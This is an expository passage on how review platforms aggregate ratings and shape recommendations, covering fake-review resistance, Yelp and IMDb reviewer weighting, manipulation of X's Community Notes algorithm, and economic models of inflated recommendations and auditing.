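When honest reviewers agree closely, fake ratings stand out and barely move the median or the trimmed mean. When honest ratings are somewhat spread out, trimming hardly helps, because it removes three honest 2s along with the three fakes, leaving the trimmed mean almost as high as the plain mean. When opinion is split, the median does worst, because the three fakes turn a tie into a majority for five stars.

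Trimming gave the best protection against the worst possible attack in Guo and Kong's model, but the last row shows that it can do more harm than a plain average against a particular attack. Opinion is often split on some sites because people with strong feelings are the most likely to post.

### Strictness, accuracy and date

None of these averages uses any information about who wrote a review or when. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, built one that does, from 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 restaurants in Seattle between 2004 and 2010. In their model, a reviewer forms an impression of the restaurant's current quality, which is right on average but imprecise. The rating is then

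(1 − ρ) × (impression + personal leaning) + ρ × (best estimate from the impression and earlier reviews).

The leaning is negative for a strict reviewer. The weight ρ is positive for a reviewer who moves towards the crowd and negative for one who exaggerates their disagreement with it. The method estimates these quantities for different types of reviewer, infers the impression behind each rating, and averages the impressions, giving more weight to accurate and recent ones.

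Yelp gives an "elite" badge to people who write many good reviews, but these reviewers were only slightly more accurate than others. Their impressions had a standard deviation of 0.93 stars around the restaurant's true quality, against 0.99 for everyone else, so an elite review deserves about 12% more weight. Elite reviewers also followed the crowd very slightly, while others moved slightly away from it (ρ of about −0.12). For example, a non-elite diner who expected four stars from earlier reviews, had a three-star impression, and still thinks four is the best estimate would give about 2.9.

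Review dates mattered much more. Restaurants change chefs and managers, and Dai and colleagues estimated that quality drifts by about 0.15 stars in a typical quarter. By these figures, if a restaurant gets one review a week, the most accurate average gives a year-old review about 12% of the weight of a new one. With one review a quarter, the figure is about 55%, because the restaurant has fewer recent reviews.

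Ratings also tended to fall as a restaurant aged. Dai and colleagues could not tell from the data whether restaurants got worse or later reviewers were stricter, so they calculated the adjusted average under each assumption. If later reviewers were stricter, the simple average was more than 0.15 stars away from the adjusted one for 41% of restaurants at the end of the period, and more than 0.25 stars away for 19%. If restaurants got worse, the shares were 19% and 5%. Averaging only the last 6, 12 or 18 months of reviews gave results even further from the adjusted average than the simple average was, because many restaurants have few reviews.

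The researchers had no independent measure of restaurant quality and could not observe diners who never wrote a review. Their simulations show that the adjusted average is more accurate if the model is right. In an online survey of 239 people, 87% wanted recent reviews to count for more, which gives the approach some support.

Weighting reviews by date makes ratings more vulnerable to short bursts of fake reviews. Suppose a three-star restaurant with 100 reviews and one new review a week receives three fake five-star reviews in a row. The simple average rises by 0.06 stars. The date-weighted average rises by 0.23 and takes about four months to lose half of that. The fakes eventually affect the date-weighted average less than the simple one, but sellers who buy reviews in short campaigns care about the next few weeks. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a single extreme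 rating.

They also suggest that a site might keep the simple average because it is easy to explain, and because a site that sells advertising to restaurants could be accused of helping its advertisers if it adjusted their scores. Amazon has nonetheless replaced its simple average with one that uses machine learning.

### Experts who are hard to please

The Yelp estimates give experts' reviews slightly more weight for their accuracy. Giving them much more weight can backfire if experts are also stricter. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens studied more than 9,000 films on IMDb, with over 650 million ratings, for *Management Science* and summarise the study in *How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings* (2025). IMDb shows separate scores from its 1,000 most active users, who scored 98% of the films lower than the average user did. They also watched better films. Among films of the same year, genre and popularity,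 those with an award or nomination received over 5% more ratings from the top 1,000.

Better films are thus rated by stricter viewers. Suppose casual viewers give a festival film 8 and a popular comedy 7.7, and strict viewers give each film one point less. Half of the festival film's raters are strict, compared with a tenth of the comedy's. The festival film then averages 7.5 and the comedy 7.6, although both groups prefer the festival film. If the site counts each strict viewer's rating three times, the averages become 7.25 and 7.45, so the gap doubles.

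The remedy is to correct for strictness before weighting reviews. Bondi and colleagues did this with 15 million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They compared each user's ratings with the average for the same films, raised the ratings of consistently harsh users, and recalculated the averages. Because the new averages changed the estimates of who was harsh, they repeated these steps until the averages stabilized. The corrected ratings matched festival awards and nominations more closely than the originals did. Awards are an imperfect test because festival juries may share the tastes of heavy film-watchers. However, the top 1,000 users and ordinary users mostly liked the same films, so taste probably explains little of the improvement.

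Correcting for reviewer leniency also weakens some fake reviews without the platform having to identify them. An account that gives everything five stars looks lenient, so its praise counts for less. The correction does not help with an account that has posted only once, because there are no other ratings to show how lenient the account is.

Reviewers' strictness depends on the site. On Yelp, Dai and colleagues found no significant difference between elite and other reviewers when they allowed the two groups to differ in strictness, accuracy and conformity.

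### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Correcting individual reviewers does not help much when a large group shares the same bias, because the group's agreement then looks like evidence. X, formerly Twitter, faces this problem in Community Notes, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. X shows a note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), mostly at Twitter, describe the method. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can test this system in ways they cannot test Yelp's filter.

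Each rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. The formula predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. The last term describes viewpoint. Users tend to like notes whose f_n has the same sign as their f_u and dislike notes whose f_n has the opposite sign. The note's score, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to further checks.

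To see the effect, suppose μ is 0.17, all users are equally generous, and the two camps have f_u of 0.5 and −0.5. Leaving out the penalty, the scores would be:

| Camp A rates helpful | Camp B rates helpful | Helpful share overall | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0.33 | 1.0 | no |
| 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.33 | 1.0 | no |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.4 | yes |

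In the second row, 85 more supporters from the same camp do not raise the note's score, though they would easily win a majority vote. This is the system's main protection against groups that rate together.

The penalty makes the system slow. Laprevotte (2026) calculated in *Needs More Ratings* that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With k real ratings, the score is multiplied by k/(k + 9), so the note in the last row needs 16 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. According to Laprevotte, about a third of the notes that fail only on their score would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already have. However, 69% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from established raters after three days.

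Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of X's data on 857,256 notes, this rule reproduced 75% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. Randomly sampled raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's method would have published. The rule also fixes a flaw in X's current formula, where an extra "helpful" rating can sometimes lower a note's score.

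### Manipulating the notes

A group of raters may be able to block a good note even if it cannot get a bad one published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. The system missed about 1% of the helpful notes when every honest rater rated every note. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% in most settings, even without manipulation. If 5% to 20% of raters then marked down helpful notes from one side, they could suppress nearly all of those notes without affecting the other side's. The share needed depended on how polarised the other raters were.

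X tries to exclude raters who indiscriminately mark down helpful notes by ignoring people whose ratings match its final decisions less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this worked until about 12% of raters were doing so. Beyond that, they changed the final decisions, so their ratings matched and the filter no longer removed them.

There is some evidence of such attempts on the real site. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful. The note became public about three hours after the post and lost its status roughly a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and one other. They could not show that the request caused the change, since notes also lose their status through ordinary ratings.

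Groups can also push notes up. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and X's own team, tested the core formula on X's past ratings. It found that coordinated accounts that appeared to hold different views could have pushed up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold, with fewer than ten ratings per note. They could not do this for notes scored low enough to count as "not helpful". The test left out X's other defences, such as software that looks for accounts that rate together.

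X has since added a check. It asks a sample of contributors to rate notes, recalculates each note's score from their ratings alone, and withholds the note if the result is too far from the score based on all ratings. A group trying to sway a note's score cannot choose whether its members are sampled. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of users, such a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts. Product sites could do the same by inviting randomly chosen buyers to review and comparing their average rating with that of volunteers.

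Rules about who may take part can also distort the ratings. Since September 2022, contributors have needed a record of agreeing with the final decisions on notes before they can write their own. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 42% to 36%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. Theory predicts these changes when raters are rewarded for agreement without a correction for surprise. However, Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so other changes may have contributed. Raters who joined before the rule shifted more than those who joined just after it, but the earlier raters had also been through the change of owner.

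Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest judging raters by how consistently they differ from the formula's predictions, so someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. In their tests, this approach predicted new ratings better than the existing method.

A product site could use the formula itself only if many of the same people rate many of the same things, because a rater's viewpoint has to be estimated from their past ratings. Such overlap is realistic for films but much less so for washing machines.

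### What the reader sees

Rounding ratings for display can undo careful filtering and weighting. Yelp rounds averages to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 shows 3 stars and one averaging 3.26 shows 3.5, though they are almost equally good. Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, used tax records to compare the revenue of restaurants on either side of such thresholds. He found that one more star raises revenue by 5% to 9%, with independent restaurants driving the effect.

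Rounding also makes fake reviews more effective for restaurants just below a rounding threshold. A restaurant with 100 reviews and an average of 3.24 needs only one fake five-star review to display an extra half star. If a half star has half the effect of a full star, it is worth between 2.5% and 4.5% of revenue. A restaurant with the same number of reviews and an average of 3.0 would need 15 fakes.

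Some sites, including Amazon since 2023, also show an AI-written summary of the reviews. Such a summary is also an aggregation rule, but it has no formula that outsiders can examine. If it reports the points that reviews mention most often, a few fake reviews can have a large effect. Suppose ten honest reviewers each mention two features of a laptop, and each of ten features comes up twice. Three fake reviews that all praise the battery would make it the most frequently mentioned feature, even though fewer than a quarter of the reviews are fake.

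The evidence on AI as an aggregator is stronger for Community Notes. Laprevotte describes how De and colleagues had a language model combine several proposed notes into one, then scored the results with a second model trained to predict helpfulness. They did this because 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never showed any. A method like this still relies on human ratings to define helpfulness, so it can inherit their biases.

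Readers seem cautious about AI answers. Localogy's *Yelp Quantifies AI's Trust Gap* (2026) describes a Yelp survey in which only 15% of respondents trusted AI search engines "a lot" and 63% said they checked the results against other sources, such as news or review sites. Yelp competes with those search engines, and the survey did not ask about review summaries.

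## What a platform can do with users' willingness to follow it

A platform that filters and weights its reviews well still has to choose how to use the information. Users will follow any recommendation rule that leaves them at least as well off as ignoring it, so the platform can make its advice less useful to them than it could be and still keep its audience.

In the running example, a platform that knows which products are good can also recommend up to a third of the bad ones before users would do better to ignore its advice. At that limit, the share of products that sell rises from half to two thirds, so a platform paid per sale earns a third more, but the user's gain falls from 0.5 to zero. The user is then indifferent between following the advice and ignoring it, so a cautious platform would stop a little short of the limit. Recommending three in ten of the bad products leaves the user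 a gain of 0.05 and reduces sales by only 2.5% from their level at the limit.

The platform can use the 0.5 to raise revenue, to learn about new products, or to serve some users better than others.

### Inflated recommendations and prices

The price in the running example is fixed. A firm that sets its own price may have no need to inflate its recommendations, because it can charge for honest ones. Peitz and Sobolev, in *Inflated Recommendations*, work out when such a firm still profits from inflating its recommendations.

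The firm has two kinds of users. Flexible users know what the product is worth to them, say 100. Picky users find that it suits them half the time. It is worth 120 to them if it does and 40 if it doesn't. The product costs 85 to supply. The firm can tell from its data which picky users the product will suit, but it cannot charge picky and flexible users different prices on the platform. It can also sell through a website without recommendations, but that site is less convenient, which lowers the product's value to everyone by 10.

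If all users were picky, the firm would be honest. It would charge 120, recommend the product only when it fits, and keep the whole gain of 35 per sale. Each sale of a product that doesn't fit would destroy 45 of value, and the firm would bear that loss because users pay only what they expect the product to be worth.

Flexible users won't buy at a price of 120, and a price of 100 leaves each well-matched picky user a surplus of 20. The firm can capture that surplus by inflating its recommendations. If it also recommends the product to one in three badly matched picky users, a picky user who gets a recommendation has a 75% chance of a good match and expects a value of ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 40 = 100, equal to the price. The share of bad matches to recommend is (high value − flexible value)/(flexible value − low value), here 20/60. For 100 users, 40 of them picky, the options compare as follows.

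| Policy | Price | Buyers | Firm's profit | Users' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good matches and one bad match in three | 100 | 87 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Honest recommendations, one price | 100 | 80 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Honest recommendations, flexible users buy on the website | 120 on the platform, 90 on the website | 80 | 1,000 | 0 |

The firm inflates its recommendations. About seven users buy a product that doesn't suit them and lose 60 each, which cancels the gains of the 20 who are pleased with it. Inflating earns the firm more until picky users make up 57% of the market, after which it prefers honest recommendations at a price of 120.

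The outcome is the same if a separate seller sets the price and gives the platform a share of its profit. The seller could make 300 by abandoning the platform and selling to flexible users on the website, so the platform leaves it 300 and keeps 1,000. The platform keeps the seller at the price of 100 by threatening to recommend the product to everybody at any other price, which would make the recommendations worthless.

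A law requiring honest recommendations can raise or lower the total gain. If 20 of 100 users are picky, everyone whom the product suits buys it on the platform for 100, and the total gain rises from 1,400 to 1,550, of which users receive 200. If 40 are picky, the platform earns more by taking the entire profit from well-matched picky users and letting flexible users go to the website, and the total gain falls from 1,300 to 1,000. By Peitz and Sobolev's formulas, the law lowers the total gain when picky users make up between about 34% and 57% of the market. The firms bear that loss, because users in that range gain nothing with or without the law. When picky users are fewer, users gain from the law.

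A law that depends on the seller's price would always work. The regulator could require the platform to recommend honestly if the seller charges 96.25, and to recommend the product to everybody at any other price. The seller would then charge 96.25, the total gain would reach its maximum of 1,600, and users would receive 700. But to calculate 96.25, the regulator has to know the seller's costs, what flexible users will pay and how many users are picky.

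An intermediary that charges fees to both sides can have the opposite bias and recommend too few trades. *Revenue Maximization Mechanisms for an Uninformed Mediator with Communication Abilities* (Fan and Shen, 2024) studies one that asks a seller about quality and a buyer about taste, then recommends whether to trade. In the paper's example, quality and taste are each uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The item is worth taste × quality to the buyer and 1.5 × quality to the seller, so trading would benefit the pair half the time. The intermediary earns most by recommending a trade only if taste is at least 2.5 − 0.75/quality, which happens about 5% of the time.

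The intermediary never recommends items with quality above 1.5. Sellers would like to claim high quality to be paid more, and the intermediary keeps them honest by making items sell less often the higher their reported quality. The most eager buyer pays 2.375 for an item that is worth 2.5 on average, so that buyer is right to follow the recommendation, even though an item of the lowest quality would be worth only 2. In this model, buyers and sellers can trade only through the intermediary. If they could trade directly, many of the pairs it turns away would do so.

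### Over-recommending new products

People who try a new product produce information that later users get without having to go first. If nobody expects to benefit from going first, the platform never learns whether the product is good. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015) shows that a platform can still learn this by recommending some products that it has no evidence for.

Their two-period example uses the running example's payoffs. Suppose a new film is 70% likely to be good. Viewers stay away because they need to be 75% sure. The platform's own research identifies 20% of good films and never mistakes a bad film for a good one. One audience decides whether to watch today, and another of equal size decides tomorrow. If a share α of today's audience watches a good film, the platform learns with probability α that it is good.

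A platform that recommends only films it knows to be good recommends 14% of them, and each audience gains 0.14. Now suppose that when research finds nothing, the platform still recommends the film to a share α of today's audience. Films of this kind are good in 56 cases out of 100 and bad in 30, so today's audience gets

0.14 + α × (0.56 − 3 × 0.30) = 0.14 − 0.34α.

This stays at zero or above as long as α is at most 0.41. At that level, today's audience breaks even. Tomorrow's audience gains 0.14 + 0.56 × 0.41 = 0.37, because the platform now knows about many more good films. The combined gain rises from 0.28 to 0.37.

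Che and Hörner's full model runs in continuous time, with users arriving steadily. Let ℓ₀ be the odds that the product is good at release, ℓ the platform's current odds if no good news has arrived, and k the odds at which a user is willing to buy. The platform can recommend the product without evidence to at most a share

(ℓ₀ − ℓ)/(k − ℓ)

of users. At release ℓ equals ℓ₀, so the share is zero. Users know that the platform cannot have learned anything yet, and a recommendation would not convince them. As time passes, it becomes more plausible that the platform has found something, which gives it cover for recommending products about which it has found nothing.

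In one of their numerical cases, the product has a 50% chance of being good, and users will try it only if they are at least two-thirds sure that it is. By their formulas, the share of users who get an unfounded recommendation rises from zero to 31% over 1.8 units of time. The platform then stops making these recommendations, because the lack of good news has lowered its estimate that the product is good to 35%. If the platform could order people to try the product, it would have everyone do so and stop after 0.6 units without good news. Users who follow a recommendation during the build-up break even on average, and those who arrive later benefit.

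The schedule depends on whether ratings are public, whether users can wait, and what the platform knows about them. A public rating is the same for everyone, so the platform cannot mislead only some users. Instead, it picks a random moment to post an unfounded good rating and withdraws it once its own estimate has fallen too far. This produces less learning than private recommendations do. Users who can put off their decision would rather let others go first. In the film example, if viewers lose a tenth of their gain by waiting, the largest workable α drops from 41% to under 2%. In the continuous model, the platform's best response is to say nothing for a while after release, then issue a burst of recommendations and taper off. If the platform doesn't know how much users mind a disappointing purchase, complete honesty may be best.

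Che and Hörner suggest that this is a reason for a well-meaning platform to tolerate some inflation in its ratings. Their argument applies to new products with few reviews, not to established ones.

The scheme needs users who know less than the platform. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) studies what happens when users also get information from friends or the radio. In its example, an established option is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1, which the platform learns when the first user tries it. A new option is worth 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The first user picks the established option because it is worth 0.5 on average. The platform can then send the second user to the new option whenever the established one is worth less than 0.8. That user infers that the established option is worth 0.4 on average,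 the same as the new one, so they have no reason to refuse.

Suppose, however, that half of all users privately know what earlier users experienced, and the platform cannot tell which half. A user who knows that the established option is worth 0.6 will not try the new one. If the platform makes only recommendations that every user would accept, nobody tries the new option once the established one has turned out better than 0.4, and the average loss per user never shrinks. Chakarov and colleagues prove that in this example the platform can still make that loss shrink towards zero by sending other kinds of message, even if users may choose anything that is not clearly worse given what they know. They also prove that in other examples no message can achieve this.

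### Strict ratings, lenient ratings and minority tastes

A platform can also influence how its users rate. Uber, for example, has told riders that five stars means the ride went without issues. Benkert and Schmutzler (2026) cite this example in *A Theory of Likes* and ask which rating standard serves users best and which sells the most when every rating is honest.

In their model, a product can be good for everyone, bad for everyone, or one of two controversial types that some people love and others dislike. A user chooses between a product that one previous buyer has rated and a similar unrated one. The previous buyer gives a "like" if the product's value to them met the standard the platform sets. Suppose 20% of products are good, 20% are bad, and 30% are of each controversial type. A good product is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Eighty per cent of people value the first controversial type at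 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and the rest have the opposite tastes. The gains below are measured against choosing without a rating.

| People give a "like" to | Rated products that sell | Gain for the majority | Gain for the minority | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only products that are good for everyone | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| whatever suits their own taste | 50% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
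| everything except bad products | 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The middle standard is best on average, but most of the likes come from people with majority tastes, which leaves people with minority tastes worse off. If controversial products were even more common, people with minority tastes could do better by buying what others disliked.

A platform paid per sale would choose the lenient standard in the last row. Benkert and Schmutzler prove that the most lenient standard always sells the most when good products are at least as common as bad ones, whatever people's tastes. When tastes are evenly divided, lenient ratings also suit users if bad products outnumber good ones, because users then benefit most from knowing what to avoid, and lenient ratings show that best. If good products outnumber bad ones, strict ratings are better for users, but the platform still sells more with lenient ones.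 With 40% good products, 20% bad ones and evenly divided tastes, the strictest standard is worth 0.16 to users and sells 40% of rated products, while the most lenient is worth 0.12 and sells 80%.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) tested ratings with 2,279 participants on Prolific, a site for paid online tasks. Each participant could keep £2.50 or pay £1.70 for one of two quizzes about public figures, which paid 45p per correct answer. Half the participants were under 30 and half over 50. In one version, one quiz was easier for everybody, while in the other, each quiz suited a different age group. Participants arrived one at a time in groups of 30 and saw the average ratings left by those before them.

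When one quiz was easier for everybody, ratings raised the earnings of the last 15 people in each group by 14% compared with participants who saw none. The share of quiz-takers who picked the easier quiz rose from 32% to 73%. When the age groups differed, ratings did not change average earnings. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about 10%, so a gain of 14% in this version is unlikely.

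Within that average, each group of 30 tended to drift towards one quiz, depending on the tastes of whoever happened to arrive first. When the quiz for younger people led by one extra star, younger participants earned £0.77 more. Older participants earned £0.19 less, which was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

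They also tried three remedies. Showing participants only the ratings from their own age group raised late arrivals' earnings by 13% compared with ordinary ratings. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had at least five made no difference. A personalised recommendation, based on the earlier results of similar people, raised earnings by £0.31 compared with no information, and 91% of participants followed it. Yet people who took the quiz that suited them earned about £0.40 less under this system than with ratings from their own age group. The system always recommended a quiz and never the safe £2.50, so it may have drawn in people who would have done better to stay out, but the data are inconclusive.

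### If the platform can quietly change its rule

All the rules so far assume that the platform does what users believe it does. Suppose users trust the platform to recommend only one bad product in three, and the platform earns a fee per sale. It can then recommend everything, and the user loses 1 on average. Users who expect this will ignore the advice. The platform then sells nothing, like the lone marketer, so it would be better off if it could commit to a rule in advance.

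Experts' honesty also depends on the platform's promise. Two marketers report truthfully because the platform promises to reject any product they disagree about, but a platform paid per sale would rather recommend those products. Once the marketers realise this, each has a reason to call bad products good.

Even a platform that cares only about its users' total welfare may want to break its promises. In the film example, the platform promises to recommend unproven films to no more than 41% of today's audience, for a combined gain of 0.37. If it instead recommended every film to everybody, today's audience would lose 0.2 on average and tomorrow's would gain 0.7, for a total gain of 0.5. But today's audience would then have less reason to believe the platform about the next film. Commitment is unnecessary only if the platform has no wish to depart from the rule after seeing the reports, as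 when it wants each user to make the best choice and three independent experts agree.

Losing users' trust is a real punishment, but Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, find that it leaves the platform a lot of room. Their platform labels sellers "good" or "bad" and takes a commission on each sale. Honest sellers deliver and dishonest ones keep the money, and sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. Buyers know how accurate the labels are. A buyer gains r from an honest seller and loses 1 to a dishonest one, while the seller earns r or 1 before paying a commission of c. If the platform labels every honest seller correctly, it can call dishonest sellers "good" up to a proportion of

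(r − c)/(1 − c).

With r = 0.85 and c = 0.72, this is 46%. Beyond that point, dishonest sellers earn more than honest ones, the honest ones disappear, and buyers stop buying.

Below the limit, mislabelling sellers can benefit the platform. Suppose the platform recognises 90% of honest sellers and raises the share of dishonest sellers it calls "good" from 10% to 30%. In the model, the proportion of visits that end in a sale rises only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.8%, while the average buyer's payoff falls by about 6%, from 0.69 to 0.65. If accuracy costs money, the platform may even profit from spending money to make dishonest sellers harder to recognise. These results assume that buyers know the error rates. A platform that could hide them would have more room to mislabel sellers.

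### What users and auditors can check

A user can easily disprove a platform's claim of perfect honesty. If the platform says that it never recommends bad products but actually recommends one in three of them, a quarter of its recommended products are bad. A user who buys eleven recommended products then has a 96% chance of getting at least one bad one.

It is much harder to tell whether a platform that admits to some inflation has gone too far. If the platform raises the share of bad products it recommends from a third to a half, the share of its recommendations that are good drops from 75% to 67%, and a user who follows it now loses 0.25 on average. Detecting the change with reasonable confidence takes about 180 purchases, which would take one shopper years but might take a consumer group with pooled purchase records only a few days. Peitz and Sobolev rely on similar pooling to justify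 their assumption that users know the rule, imagining a few early buyers who publicly report whether they got a recommendation and how the product turned out.

The quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt that individuals would notice this on their own. Participants followed the higher rating about as often when tastes differed as when one quiz was better for everyone, although following it brought no significant gain when tastes differed.

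Platforms sometimes change their rules without announcing it. Peitz and Sobolev cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon had adjusted its secret search algorithm to favour listings that were more profitable for the company. Auditors can detect such changes in several ways, each with a weakness.

- The auditor can buy a random sample of recommended products and test them. This needs no access to the platform's software, but it works only where a test can settle whether a product is good, and it describes the past.
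- The platform can publish its code and data, as X does for Community Notes, so that anyone can recalculate the results. Publishing experts' reports would destroy the confidentiality that many of the rules depend on, so for those rules the auditor would have to work in private.
- A rule that involves chance needs proof that the platform didn't choose the outcome. It can lock in its random numbers before any reports arrive, by publishing a coded version that it cannot alter later, and reveal them afterwards.

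In Che and Hörner's model, users follow the platform's recommendations even though they know what share of them lack evidence. A platform that deliberately over-recommends can therefore publish that share, let an auditor confirm it, and still be followed, as long as nobody reveals which recommendations lack evidence.

Disclosing payments is a weaker safeguard. In 2019, Britain's competition authority published principles for hotel-booking sites that aim to make hidden payments from hotels transparent. Users who learn of these payments know that the site has a motive to inflate its recommendations, but not how much it inflates them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further and forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products. That removes one motive for inflating recommendations, but platforms still have a motive to sell more of everything.

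### What competition changes

If users could see each platform's rule, competition would give them the value of the advice. A platform that recommends one bad product in three gives the user nothing. A rival with the same information could recommend three in ten, leave the user a gain of 0.05 and take the whole audience, and a third platform could then undercut the rival. This would continue until no platform recommended bad products. If users cannot see the rules, a platform that secretly recommends more bad products earns more from each user and loses users only as they find out, which the purchase figures above suggest happens slowly.

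Useful over-recommendation can survive competition between platforms. Che and Hörner argue that platforms competing on membership fees, each with a large catalogue of old and new products, would have to offer the recommendation schedule that is best for users over time. Members who try an unproven film for the benefit of others gain more from what earlier members discovered about the rest of the catalogue than they lose by trying it. The argument requires members to believe the platform's promise to follow the schedule. It would also weaken if a rival could copy the discoveries without asking its own members to try unproven products.

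Competition for sellers could make ratings less accurate. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin found that a platform free to set a high commission usually chooses accurate labels, because honest sellers are left with thin margins and survive only if buyers can recognise them. If competition pushed the commission in their example down from 0.72 to 0.45, sellers would keep more of each sale, and the platform could label 73% of dishonest sellers "good" without losing its market, up from 46%. They leave a full analysis of competing platforms to future work, so it remains open whether buyers' ability to move to a more accurate rival would offset this.
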